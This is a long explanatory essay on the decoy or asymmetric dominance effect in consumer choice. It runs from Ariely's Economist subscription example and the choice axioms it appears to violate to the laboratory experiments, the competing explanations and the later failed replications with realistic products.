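# The Economist subscription decoy and asymmetric dominance in choice

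## The Economist offer and the rule of choice it seems to break

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect, occurs when adding an inferior option to a set raises the share of people who choose one of the other options. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first demonstrated it in experiments in 1982. It matters to sellers, who decide what goes on a price list, and to decision theorists, because the usual models of rational choice rule it out.

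The best-known illustration is a subscription page from The Economist's website, which the behavioural economist Dan Ariely described in *Predictably Irrational* (2008), reprinted in *The Irrational Bundle*. The page listed a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and print and web together, also for $125. Ariely put the three offers to 100 students at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Sixteen chose web only, nobody chose print only, and 84 chose the bundle. When Ariely removed the print-only offer, 68 chose web only and 32 chose the bundle.

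| Offer | Price | Paper magazine | Web access | Role | Votes, three offers | Votes, two offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | $59 | no | yes | competitor | 16 | 68 |
| Print only | $125 | yes | no | decoy | 0 | – |
| Print and web (the bundle) | $125 | yes | yes | target | 84 | 32 |

A menu is the set of options in one choice. On this menu, print only is the decoy, the bundle is the target (the option the decoy should help), and web only is the competitor. The bundle dominates print only because it costs the same, includes the same paper magazine and adds the website. Web only is $66 cheaper than print only and includes web access, but it doesn't dominate print only because it lacks the paper magazine, and someone who likes to read on paper could sensibly pay the difference. This arrangement is called asymmetric dominance because the decoy is no better than the target in any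 respect and worse in one, but is better than the competitor in some respect.

The Economist offer fits another definition of the term less well. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), a psychology paper on judgments of shapes, distinguishes comparing options attribute by attribute from comparing them as wholes, which is tested by what people pick when they see two options at a time. On the whole-option definition, the decoy should lose to the target but not to the competitor. Print only would probably lose to both. In the two-offer vote, 68 students preferred web only to the bundle. If they also preferred the bundle to print only, and their preferences were transitive, they must have preferred web only to print only. So about two thirds of the students would presumably have chosen either of the other offers over print only.

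Ariely argues that people have no internal meter for what things are worth, so they judge by comparison. Web and print are hard to compare, but the bundle is easy to compare with print only, and Ariely argues that looking better in the easy comparison makes the bundle look better overall, even next to web only. The book's parallel is a choice between holidays in Rome and Paris, each with free breakfast. Adding a Rome holiday without breakfast supposedly makes Rome with breakfast more attractive relative to Paris. Standard theory rejects this last step because being better than a worse Rome holiday is, on its face, no reason to prefer Rome with breakfast to Paris.

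### Where the example comes from

Lee (2014) noted in an article for Stanford's business school that the example had appeared in print four years before the book. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004) reproduced the subscription page as a real menu with a decoy in *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, a commentary in a marketing journal, and reported a classroom test. Of 29 MBA students who saw all three offers, 21 (72%) chose the bundle and eight chose the web-only offer. In a second group of 30, who saw the page without the print-only offer, 13 (43%) chose the bundle.

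The 29-point gap is an imprecise estimate because the groups were small. Its standard error is the square root of (0.724 × 0.276 / 29) + (0.433 × 0.567 / 30), or about 12.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 53 points. This is good evidence of some effect in that classroom (t = 2.4, p < .02 in the commentary), but poor evidence of its size. Ariely's gap of 52 points, with 100 students in each group, is the larger of the two classroom figures and the one that became famous. The same calculation gives it an interval of roughly 40 to 64 points. The two gaps differ by 23 points, with a standard error of about 14, so the results are just about compatible.

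It is unclear whether The Economist meant the print-only option as a decoy. In his book, Ariely allows that the offer may have been a typographical error, but says he suspects that the magazine's marketers were manipulating him. In a 2008 talk, *Are We In Control Of Our Own Decisions?*, he said that he phoned the magazine and eventually reached the person in charge of the website, who went to check, and that the advertisement then disappeared with "no explanation". A later trade article, The Fix's *Bild's subscription offer evolution proves business strategies are meant to be challenged*, attributes the page to the marketing department and cites the magazine for this, but quotes no one. Even if the marketing department did create the page, the print-only price could still have been a mistake.

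The Economist would have had a financial motive for including the decoy. If 100 subscribers chose as the students did, they would pay $8,012 in total without the decoy and $11,444 with it, about 43% more. But that sum assumes that all 100 subscribe either way, and Ariely reports no sales figures from the magazine. According to SciTechDaily, The Economist later published an article about his finding, headlined "The importance of irrelevant alternatives". SciTechDaily misdescribes the test, however, saying that students in the two-offer vote chose between web only and print only, when they chose between web only and the bundle.

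### Conditions on consistent choice

The "rule of choice" in the heading is a family of conditions in the theory of choice. Some apply to a single person and some to probabilities, and the votes Ariely collected have different implications for each kind.

For a single person, write C(M) for the options that he or she would be willing to choose from menu M. Let S be a small menu and L a larger one that contains everything on S. Property alpha, a condition associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is then:

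If x is on S and x is in C(L), then x is in C(S).

In words, an option good enough to choose from the large menu is still good enough when some of the others are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains why the condition seems natural. Anyone who always picks the best option by one fixed ranking satisfies it, since whatever is at least as good as everything on L is at least as good as everything on S. The entry also gives an exception in which Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would take the apple if there were an orange beside it. Her choices break property alpha but aren't foolish, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

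A survey with one vote per student yields shares, so testing it calls for conditions on probabilities. Write P(x | M) for the probability of choosing x from menu M. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between two options should stay the same whatever else is available:

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | L) / P(y | L)

This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, in its constant-ratio form. Regularity is a weaker condition, which says only that adding options never raises the probability of choosing an option already there:

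P(x | L) ≤ P(x | S)

Luce's condition implies regularity. Suppose every option on S has some chance of being chosen. If the ratios between their probabilities stay fixed when the menu grows from S to L, each probability must be multiplied by the same factor, k, so P(x | L) = k × P(x | S) for each x on S. Summed over all the options on S, the right side equals k, because the probabilities on S sum to 1. The left side is at most 1, because the new options may take some of the total. So k is at most 1, and no option on S has become more likely to be chosen.

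Choices can satisfy regularity and still break Luce's condition. In the two-offer vote, the bundle got 32 votes and web only got 68. If a second bundle were added that differed only in the colour of its wrapper, the two bundles would probably split the 32 votes evenly and web only would keep its 68. Neither original offer's share would rise, so regularity would hold. But the ratio of the original bundle to web only would drop from 32:68 to 16:68, which Luce's condition forbids. The psychologist Amos Tversky documented this kind of pattern in 1972 as the similarity effect. Luce could still remark in 1977, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts, that no data had yet violated regularity, but the 1982 experiments produced data that did.

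The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a different condition of the same name, Kenneth Arrow's, which requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

Property alpha and regularity are closely related. In *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence*, Dasgupta brings both under a single requirement on how choices may change when a menu shrinks. If everyone in a population satisfies property alpha and picks exactly one option from each menu, then everyone who picks the bundle from three offers also picks it from two, so the bundle's share cannot be larger with three offers. If it is larger, at least one person has violated property alpha.

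### What the votes imply

Ariely's numbers break both probability conditions by a wide margin. Luce's condition requires the ratio of bundle to web only to stay constant, but it rose elevenfold, from 32:68 (0.47) to 84:16 (5.25). Since no one chose print only, the other two offers should have stayed at 32 and 68 under Luce's condition. Regularity is more permissive because it lets the bundle fall below 32, but it still rules out any rise above 32, and the bundle rose to 84. In the 2004 classroom, the ratio went from 13:17 to 21:8, and the bundle reached 72%, when the most regularity allowed was 43%.

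These figures are easier to read because nobody chose the print-only subscription. The target's absolute share is its share of all choices, and its relative share is its share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. The two are equal unless somebody picks the decoy, and only a rise in the absolute share violates regularity. The difference matters for a menu of Xerox office machines that Kivetz and colleagues also showed to MBA students. Of the students who chose either the cheapest or the mid-priced model, 22 of 31 (71%) chose the mid-priced one when the menu had only those two, and 25 of 28 (89%) did when it included an expensive third model. That rise is enough to count against Luce's constant ratio if it is not a sampling accident. But if eight or more additional students picked the expensive model, the mid-priced model's absolute share did not rise, and regularity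 was not violated.

Ariely's chapter describes another set of choices that conflicts with regularity, although nobody was asked to choose between only two options. He paired photographs of students whom others had judged about equally attractive, A and B, and made a slightly disfigured copy of each. Passers-by saw A, B and one of the two copies, and said whom they would date. On average, about 75% picked the person whose disfigured copy was on the sheet. Regularity implies that removing A's copy can't reduce A's share, and that removing B's copy can't reduce B's. In a choice between A and B alone, the two shares would therefore have to add up to about 150% or more, which is impossible.

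A person can break regularity without choosing at random or valuing anything inconsistently. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) considers people who first discard some options and then apply Luce's ratio rule to the rest. If a larger menu leads them to discard a strong rival, they choose the remaining options more often. Students who discarded the web-only offer once they noticed two offers at $125 would fit this pattern, but neither classroom test recorded how the students decided.

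The votes are less direct evidence about individuals. In the book, Ariely asks what could have "changed their minds", as if the same students had voted twice, but in the talk he says that he gave the shorter menu to another 100 students. So no student was seen to reverse a choice, and the case for reversals depends on the two groups being alike.

If the two groups were alike, each group's votes show what the other would have done. In that case, at least 52 in every 100 people would choose web only from two offers but the bundle from three, because 84 choose the bundle from three offers and only 32 choose it from two. As many as 84 in 100 could choose differently across the two menus, if 68 moved from web only to the bundle and 16 moved the opposite way. For the 2004 groups the minimum is 29 in 100, though this is as uncertain as the estimate it comes from. If the groups were not alike, some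 of the gap reflects who was in each. With 100 students in each group, chance alone cannot plausibly account for a gap of 52 points. A systematic difference between the groups could, for example if one class had more people who already read the magazine in print, and Ariely's accounts do not describe how he formed the groups.

The choices were also hypothetical. Ariely asked the students what they would choose, but nobody paid or received a magazine. Every vote went to one of the listed offers, so even a student with no interest in The Economist counted as choosing a subscription, and such a weak preference may be easy to change. Visitors to the real page could leave without buying anything. There, a decoy might draw new subscribers to the bundle, shift people to it from the web-only subscription, or put some buyers off altogether, and each would affect the publisher's revenue differently.

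## Laboratory experiments and the explanations they support

Ariely never saw the same student choose from both menus, but Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), who first demonstrated the decoy effect, asked some of their participants to choose both with and without the decoy. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* addressed the practical marketing problem of predicting how a new brand will change the shares of the brands already on sale. Many forecasters used Luce's constant ratio, which implies that a new brand takes customers from each existing brand in proportion to that brand's share. Others had built models in which a new brand takes most from the brands it resembles. Both kinds of model assumed regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one, and the evidence seemed to support it. In 1963 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had found that choices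 among gambles violated the constant ratio but satisfied regularity.

Huber and colleagues argued that such tests had left out the options most likely to break regularity. An ordinary new product attracts customers, which can hide any boost it gives an older product. Almost nobody chooses a dominated decoy, so any boost it gives should be visible.

The participants were 153 business students, who made choices in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, which for beer were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100. The table shows the four positions in which Huber and colleagues placed decoys, with beer as the example, and the target's average gain across all six categories.

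| Beer | Price | Quality | Target's average gain, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | – |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | – |
| Decoy with lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Decoy with much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy with higher price and lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

On average, a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Television sets showed the largest gain (16 points), followed by cars (13), restaurants (10.5) and beer (10). Film gained about 4 points and lotteries 2, and in each of these two categories the target lost share in two of the four comparisons. Each decoy group had at most 40 students, so some of the variation between categories is probably due to chance.

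Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases. In 69 of these they chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in 40 they did the reverse. Each switch breaks property alpha if the student's tastes stayed the same for two weeks. But the 40 reverse switches suggest that students often just changed their minds, so the evidence for the decoy effect is the excess of 29 switches in the predicted direction. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attribute the small gap to students repeating their earlier choices. The imbalance was significant at the 5% level when they ignored choices of the decoy, but only at the 10% level when they counted those choices against the target, which is the count that matters for regularity.

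In 2014 the same three researchers replied to critics who had failed to get the effect with realistic products. In *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect*, they recalled that their early choice sets had given mixed results and that they had gradually identified the ones that worked. Regularity is supposed to hold for every menu, so a few menus that reliably break it are still enough to refute it, provided the researchers collected fresh choices after settling on those menus. Otherwise they might have picked out lucky results. But the selection does undermine the use of 9 points as an estimate of a decoy's effect on a menu that nobody had tuned.

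### Three explanations

Suppose a shopper can't decide between the $1.80 beer rated 50 and the $2.60 beer rated 70, and the shop adds a $1.80 beer rated 40. Why might this make the shopper more likely to choose the beer rated 50?

One possible explanation is that the decoy makes the quality difference seem smaller. With two beers, quality runs from 50 to 70, so the competitor's 20-point advantage covers the whole range. With the decoy, quality runs from 40 to 70, and the same advantage covers only two thirds of the range. If people judge differences relative to the range they see, the target's quality disadvantage would seem smaller. Its price advantage would seem just as large, because the decoy costs the same as the target and doesn't change the price range.

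Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, proposed that people instead compare rates of exchange, an effect they called trade-off contrast. Moving from the target to the competitor costs 80 cents for 20 points of quality, or 4 cents a point. Moving from the decoy to the competitor costs 80 cents for 30 points, or about 2.7 cents a point, and moving from the decoy to the target gains 10 points at no extra cost. Next to these rates, 4 cents a point looks expensive, so the shopper is more inclined to stay with the target.

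The third explanation is that the decoy gives people a reason to choose the target. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, started from the idea that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify, to themselves or to others. Whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents is a matter of taste, but the target is indisputably better than the decoy. The shopper can use that fact to justify choosing the target, even though it has no bearing on whether the target is better than the competitor.

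The range explanation has done worst in tests. A decoy rated 30 stretches the quality range to 40 points, which should make the competitor's advantage look smaller and the target gain more. But in the 1982 data, the target gained 13 points with both the moderate and extreme versions. Simonson and Tversky also cite a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto in which changing the rate of exchange affected choices but extending the range had no significant effect.

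Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested the range explanation at a laboratory in Nottingham, where 207 people each made 28 choices among simple gambles and played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One pair was a 65% chance of £8.50 and a 45% chance of £15.50. Adding a 25% chance of £8.50 doubles the range of probabilities, from 20 percentage points to 40. Under the range explanation, a wider range makes a fixed difference matter less, so the riskier gamble's disadvantage should shrink and more people should choose it. But across the menus with this kind of decoy, the riskier gamble's share fell by 4.5 percentage points.

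The drop was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence of a reversal. But it is hard to reconcile with the range explanation, and also with the reason-based one. Both original gambles are at least as good as the added one in every respect, so the decoy gives no reason to prefer either original over the other, and the shares should not have changed.

Trade-off contrast has support from experiments in which the comparison options weren't on the menu. Simonson and Tversky first had students choose between computers that differed in price and memory. Extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for one group and 50 cents for the other. Both groups then chose from the same new pairs, where extra memory cost $2 per kilobyte. In the group used to expensive memory, 52% chose the computers with more memory, compared with 18% in the other group. Those students might reasonably have learned something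 about the price of memory, but a similar result held for gifts that mixed cash with coupons for books or CDs, where people can't learn from earlier offers how much they want a book. The menu also had no dominated option that students could have pointed to as a reason for their choice.

Simonson's evidence for the role of reasons comes from 372 students who chose among beers, cars and other products. He promised some of them confidentiality and told the others that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. Each product had two versions of the decoy, one favouring each of the two main options. Among students promised confidentiality, an option's share was on average about 24 percentage points higher when the decoy favoured it than when the decoy favoured its rival. Among students who expected to be evaluated, the difference was about 41 points. These differences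 look large next to those from 1982 partly because they combine the share an option gains when the decoy favours it with the share it loses when the decoy favours its rival.

Expecting an audience strengthens the effect, but most of it occurs without one. Simonson argues that people also want reasons for themselves, and he found some signs of this when he asked 21 graduate students to think aloud. One student had rated distance as far more important than variety in choosing a supermarket, and first picked the nearest one. The student then noticed that another supermarket was closer and had more variety than a third, and switched to it. This switch fits the reason-based explanation well, although the comparison might have made the supermarket seem better, not just easier to defend.

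Reasons can't explain all the results, though. The target beats a decoy that costs more as clearly as it beats one of lower quality, and both comparisons are easy to make. In the 1982 study, decoys that were worse only on the target's weak attribute added 13 points, while those that were worse only on its strong attribute added 4, which was not statistically significant. If a clear win were all that mattered, both kinds of decoy should have worked about equally well. I don't think these experiments support only one explanation, because contrast and reasons each explain results that the other doesn't, and people may well use both.

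### Relative and absolute shares

As with the Xerox machines, the apparent strength of the effect depends on which share one counts. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two beers, the target and the competitor. After the shop adds a third beer, 48 choose the target, 32 the competitor and 20 the new beer. The target's share of the choices between the original two has risen to 60%, which violates IIA, but its share of all choices has fallen to 48%, which regularity allows.

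Each person could have a fixed ranking of the three beers and still produce these numbers, as long as 18 of the new beer's 20 buyers would otherwise have bought the competitor and two would have bought the target. That would be strange if the new beer were plainly worse than the target, but not if most people found it only slightly less attractive. Fixed rankings could not explain a rise in the target's absolute share.

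*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably changed the relative shares of the other options but only weakly changed their absolute shares. The observations also cover two related effects, in which the added option is similar to an existing one or turns it into a compromise. The pooled evidence against IIA is much stronger than the evidence against regularity. The similarity effect had already cast doubt on IIA in 1972, so the decoy effect would be special only if it violated regularity. The meta-analysis also found that the effects depend on how the options' attributes are arranged, and that nearly all of the studies had used the same arrangement.

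Castillo's paid gambles show the same difference in strength. When he compared menus with opposite decoys, the same people shifted towards the target by about 7 points on average, compared with about 24 points in an earlier experiment by Herne. Adding a decoy to a menu of the two original gambles had a smaller effect. When each was the target, the safer gamble gained 5.3 points and the riskier one gained 1, which was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the safer gamble's gain came from a single set of gambles. Nearly half of the participants, 100 of the 207, chose the same way or almost the same way throughout, so the average shifts came from little more than half of the participants at most.

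### A registered test of how options are displayed

By the 2020s, laboratories had found that the effect appeared, vanished or reversed depending on how they presented the options. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied the main factors suspected of causing these differences together. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication.

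The experiment had 2,293 online participants in the United States, of whom 1,996 saw menus of three options. The options were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops or cars. Hasan and colleagues showed the attributes either as numbers or as bar graphs, grouped the information either by product or by attribute, and used all six possible orders of target, competitor and decoy, which made 24 conditions. In each condition, they tested whether the target received more than half of the choices that went to the target or the competitor.

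It did so significantly in 23 conditions. In the remaining one, the target's relative share was 54%, in the expected direction but short of the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow for 24 tests. The average was about 60%. The effect was somewhat stronger with numbers than with graphs (62% against 58%), but grouping by product or by attribute made no difference, contrary to a 2019 study by Cataldo and Cohen. The order of the options mattered more. The relative share was 66% when they ran decoy, target, competitor, and 56% when they ran target, competitor, decoy. People probably notice more easily that the target is better than the decoy when the two are next to each other.

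The results also give some idea of how selecting previously successful menus affects the size of the effect. Hasan and colleagues took the paper towels and highlighters from a 2014 study by Noguchi and Stewart, where the target's relative shares were 82% and 80%. With numerical displays in the new experiment, the target's combined relative share was 66% for these products and 59% for the apartments, laptops and cars, whose attribute values were new. The effect therefore also appeared with new menus, but it was stronger with the reused ones, though well below their 2014 results. The difference between new and reused menus may not be due to selection alone, because the new products were also more expensive and used different scales.

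The main analysis uses relative shares, but the counts allow a rough check on regularity. The 1,996 participants made 23,952 choices from three options, and they chose the target or the competitor in 22,524 of them. The decoy therefore received about 6% of choices, and the target's average absolute share was about 57%. Each product had one decoy for each option, so, as with Ariely's photographs, this average can't exceed 50% under regularity. With this many choices, sampling error can't plausibly explain the 7-point gap. The violation is real but modest, and it comes from hypothetical choices between products that participants knew only as pairs of numbers or bars.

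### Judging rectangles

Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the decoy effect in a task that had a correct answer rather than one based on taste. People saw three rectangles and had to pick the one with the largest area. Height and width took the place of price and quality. The target and competitor were a wide rectangle and a tall one, and the decoy was a slightly smaller version of the target. Because area determines exactly how height trades off against width, the effect can't require uncertainty about one's own tastes.

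In 2018 Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling arranged the rectangles in a triangle instead of a row and found a repulsion effect, in which the decoy made people less likely to choose the target. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers an explanation based on how clearly the decoy is inferior to each of the other options. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, but its area is only 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. Anyone who judges by area should therefore find the decoy inferior to the competitor as well as to the target.

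To test this, the researchers designed star-like shapes and had 67 students compare the options in pairs. The decoy was much more clearly inferior to the target than to the competitor when the options were stars, but this difference was smaller for rectangles. In later experiments that used the triangular layout, the stars produced a decoy effect and the rectangles produced none on average. These results support the idea that the effect depends on a clear asymmetry, but they did not reproduce the 2018 reversal.

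A simple scoring rule shows how layout could affect choice. Suppose people compare options two at a time, and an option gets a point whenever it wins. If the target and competitor tie and only the target beats the decoy, the target leads by a point. If both beat the decoy, each gets a point and the decoy gives neither an advantage. But people may compare neighbouring options more often, in which case whichever of the two is next to the decoy gets more points from beating it.

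Data on rectangles in a row mostly fit this pattern. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Evans and others in which the two orders with the competitor in the middle produced strong repulsion, while the two with the target in the middle produced a strong decoy effect. With the decoy in the middle, the rule predicts no effect, because both options are next to it. One of those orders gave a weak effect or none, but the other, with the target on the left, gave a strong decoy effect, so comparing neighbours can't fully explain the results.

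## Repeats of the Economist offer and tests with realistic products

The subscription page produced gaps of 29 and 52 points in classrooms but no gain for the bundle in larger groups. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) gave the 2004 version to people picnicking in Boston, who filled in a questionnaire in return for an ice cream bar. Half of them could also decline to subscribe. A later repeat used Google Surveys, which asks people a question before letting them read a web page. This repeat varied the order of the offers and left out the rest of the subscription page.

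| Group | People | Bundle's absolute share, without and with decoy | Chose print only | Bundle's relative share, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, 2004 | 59 | 43%, 72% | 0% | 43%, 72% |
| Ariely's students | 200 | 32%, 84% | 0% | 32%, 84% |
| Picnickers | 256 | 26%, 23% | 9% | 26%, 25% |
| Picnickers who could decline | 259 | 14%, 15% | 9% | 27%, 36% |
| Web respondents | 2,003 | 25%, 21% | 18% | 25%, 26% |

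The 95% confidence interval for the change in the bundle's absolute share is −14 to +7 percentage points for the picnickers who had to choose a subscription, and −7 to 0 for the web respondents. Both intervals exclude changes close to those in the classroom results.

Relative share rose noticeably only among the picnickers who could decline. But that estimate is based on the 67 people who chose the bundle or web only from the short menu and the 56 who did so from the long one, and its interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 25. With either menu, 48% of this group said they would buy nothing, so many of the picnickers who had to pick a subscription were probably choosing between products they didn't want.

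The print-only votes make these results harder to interpret, because few people who compared print only with the bundle should have chosen it. Some may have disliked the idea of web access or missed the price, and some web respondents probably clicked on any offer just to reach the page they wanted. Random clicks could hide a real decoy effect, because they pull the bundle's share towards a half with two offers but towards a third with three.

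In another web experiment, Frederick and colleagues corrected for random clicking by assuming that everyone who chose the decoy had clicked at random, and that equal numbers had done so on each of the other options. For the subscriptions, this would mean 177 random clicks on each of three offers, or about 265 on each of two. But only 248 people chose the bundle from two offers, so the correction would leave nobody who really wanted it. If half of the print-only votes were random, the bundle's relative share among the remaining respondents would rise from about 16% to 19%, which is within sampling error. Even if all 177 people who chose print-only had misread the page and meant to choose the bundle, its share would have been 39%, a rise of 14 points.

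In 2021 the journal PNAS retracted a 2012 paper on honesty that Ariely had co-written, after outside analysts presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one experiment. Ariely accepted their conclusion but said he had no part in collecting the data. The retraction is not direct evidence about the subscription figures.

### Numbers, pictures and things to eat

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the decoy effect depends on describing products with numbers, as most earlier experiments had done. They ran 19 studies with more realistic options, including fruit, hotel rooms, films, mints and jelly beans that people could taste. The decoy did not significantly raise the target's share in any of them. The target's share fell in 14 of the 19, partly because some people chose the decoy. Its share relative to the competitor fell in about 12.

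One study offered cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and added a half-strength grape version as the decoy. The share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance. The only significant change was a repulsion effect for bottled water, where adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water reduced the target's share from 70% to 52%.

These studies differ from the earlier experiments in many ways besides the lack of numbers. The experiments with gambles are more informative because they changed only how people saw the chance of winning. In the first, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the riskier gamble. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the riskier gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as the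 shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

The decoy's effect was probably larger with numbers than with wheels. A significant result in one format and not in the other doesn't by itself show this, but pooling the two experiments puts the effect about 13 points higher with numbers, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 23 points. People could also read the wheels accurately. In a follow-up, their average estimates were 71% and 28%, against true values of 73% and 28%.

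The television experiments support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The options were a $503 set with a high-quality picture, a $350 set with a medium-quality picture and a decoy, a $339 set with a poor picture. When picture quality was given as a numerical rating, the decoy raised the medium set's share from 33% to 57%. When it was shown with sample images, the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%. A repeat with 4,033 web respondents found an effect with ratings only after the correction for random clicks, and found no repulsion with images. As Frederick and colleagues acknowledge, a rating and an image may convey different levels of quality to the same person, so the two formats may not have presented equivalent choices.

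They also tried to reproduce earlier results with less abstract options. Simonson and Tversky had offered people $6 or a Cross pen, and some participants received what they chose. Adding a less attractive pen raised the Cross pen's share from 36% to 46%. In the repeat, where the choices were hypothetical and the decoy was a Bic, the share fell from 33% to 30% with one wording and from 38% to 32% with another.

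The paper reports 38 studies, although its breakdown by type of description adds up to 37. Four of the five studies that described every attribute with numbers found a significant decoy effect, as did two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. None of the remaining 27, which include the Economist repeats, found one.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. They made 91 attempts across 23 types of product and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than they expected from the power of their studies. According to a breakdown by Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, nine of the 37 attempts that used only numbers worked (24%), compared with two of the 54 that used words or pictures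 (4%), which is about what chance alone would produce. Even with only numbers, three quarters of the attempts failed, so numerical descriptions don't guarantee the effect.

### The replies and the conditions they set

In their 2014 reply, Huber and colleagues argued that many of these tests had not met the conditions for a decoy to work. They listed five things that can weaken the effect, some of which may have been present in the Economist repeats.

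| What can weaken the effect | Does it apply to the Economist repeats? |
|---|---|
| People already have a strong preference between target and competitor | Possibly. About three quarters chose web only from two offers, but the votes don't show how firmly they preferred it. |
| People don't notice that the decoy is inferior | Probably for some, since 9% of picnickers and 18% of web respondents chose it. |
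| People differ in their prior preferences | Possibly, but one vote per person can't show how much. |
| The decoy is unpleasant | Probably not. Print only is an ordinary magazine subscription. |
| The decoy is too attractive | Probably in the web sample, and less so among the picnickers. |

These conditions explain the web result better than the picnickers' result. Of the 141 picnickers who saw all three offers and had to subscribe, 129 rejected print only, yet the bundle did no better among them. Some may still not have compared print only with the bundle, because a person looking for the cheapest offer can pick web only without checking what the other two include. Strong preferences for web only could also have limited the effect, but 68% of Ariely's students chose web only from two offers, close to the picnickers' 74%, and he still found a very large effect.

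The reply works well against some of the other studies. A mouldy orange or a dirt-flavoured jelly bean might put people off the better version, and the 13% of people who chose the decoy hotel room may not have seen it as inferior. The reply works badly against the gambles, because almost nobody chose the decoy, whether the chances appeared as numbers or on wheels. In the second experiment, the decoy offered the same chance of a smaller prize. Huber and colleagues accepted the gamble result as a real limit of the effect.

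Simonson called the replications "misguided" in the title of his reply. He told Lee for the Stanford article that the effect can occur only if people perceive that one option is clearly better than another. He wouldn't necessarily expect it for the freshness of fruit or the picture on a television, where people may judge quality directly instead of comparing. His paper offered a new demonstration in which 95 people chose a paper shredder. Among those who saw only a seven-sheet model for $56.95 and a ten-sheet model for $74.54, about 21% chose the more expensive one. Among those who also saw a third model that was worse than the ten-sheet one in both capacity and price, 36% did.

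This is weak support. The percentages fit 10 of 48 people and 17 of 47, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of 33. The shredders were also described by price and number of sheets, and the critics had themselves found the effect with numerical descriptions of this kind.

Simonson's condition is reasonable, but researchers can use it to excuse any failure unless they check separately whether people saw the decoy as inferior. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, built this check into a test with films. Participants first rated 200 films from 1 to 7, and the researchers used these ratings to make menus for each person. The target and competitor had the same rating, and the decoy was a film similar to the target that the person had rated at least three points lower. This design dealt with strong preferences, differences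 between people and unnoticed inferiority.

The first experiment found no effect, but participants often didn't see the decoy as similar to its target. A second experiment used more detailed genre information and separate similarity ratings to find better matches, and also found no effect. The failures with realistic products therefore can't all be due to people having a favourite or failing to notice which option was worse.

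The films may still have lacked a clear asymmetry. If a person rated both the target and the competitor 6 and the decoy 3, the decoy was equally inferior to both, and only its similarity to the target could favour the target. The rectangles had much the same problem, and the Economist menu probably does too. If the effect needs a clearer asymmetry, the Economist menu is a poor test of it, and the classroom results are harder to explain.

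### Visual quantities and visual kinds

The effect can also occur when products are shown in pictures. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, had about 1,500 people choose between photographed bottles of olive oil. The bigger bottle held more oil and cost more. Each decoy matched one of the bottles in size and price but was only partly full. Adding the big decoy raised the big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding the small decoy raised the small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%.

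These figures exclude the 24 people who chose a decoy, but that can't explain the result. Even if all 24 had been in the group with the big decoy, the big bottle's absolute share there would have been about 67%, which still violates regularity. The effect also persisted after adding price tags, moving the decoy to the side and separating it from its target. In another experiment, people chose a seat for watching two debaters. Each main seat was close to one debater and far from the other, and moving the decoy seat from left to right raised the right-hand main seat's share from 40% to 58%.

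Brendl and colleagues distinguish visual attributes that people see as amounts, such as volume or distance, from those seen as kinds, such as colour or shape. A full bottle can look fuller next to a half-empty one, but colour doesn't benefit from comparison in any useful sense. Sharing a colour may instead lead people to group the target with the decoy, so that the decoy's faults count against both. In experiments with 6,005 adults, attributes seen as kinds produced repulsion effects.

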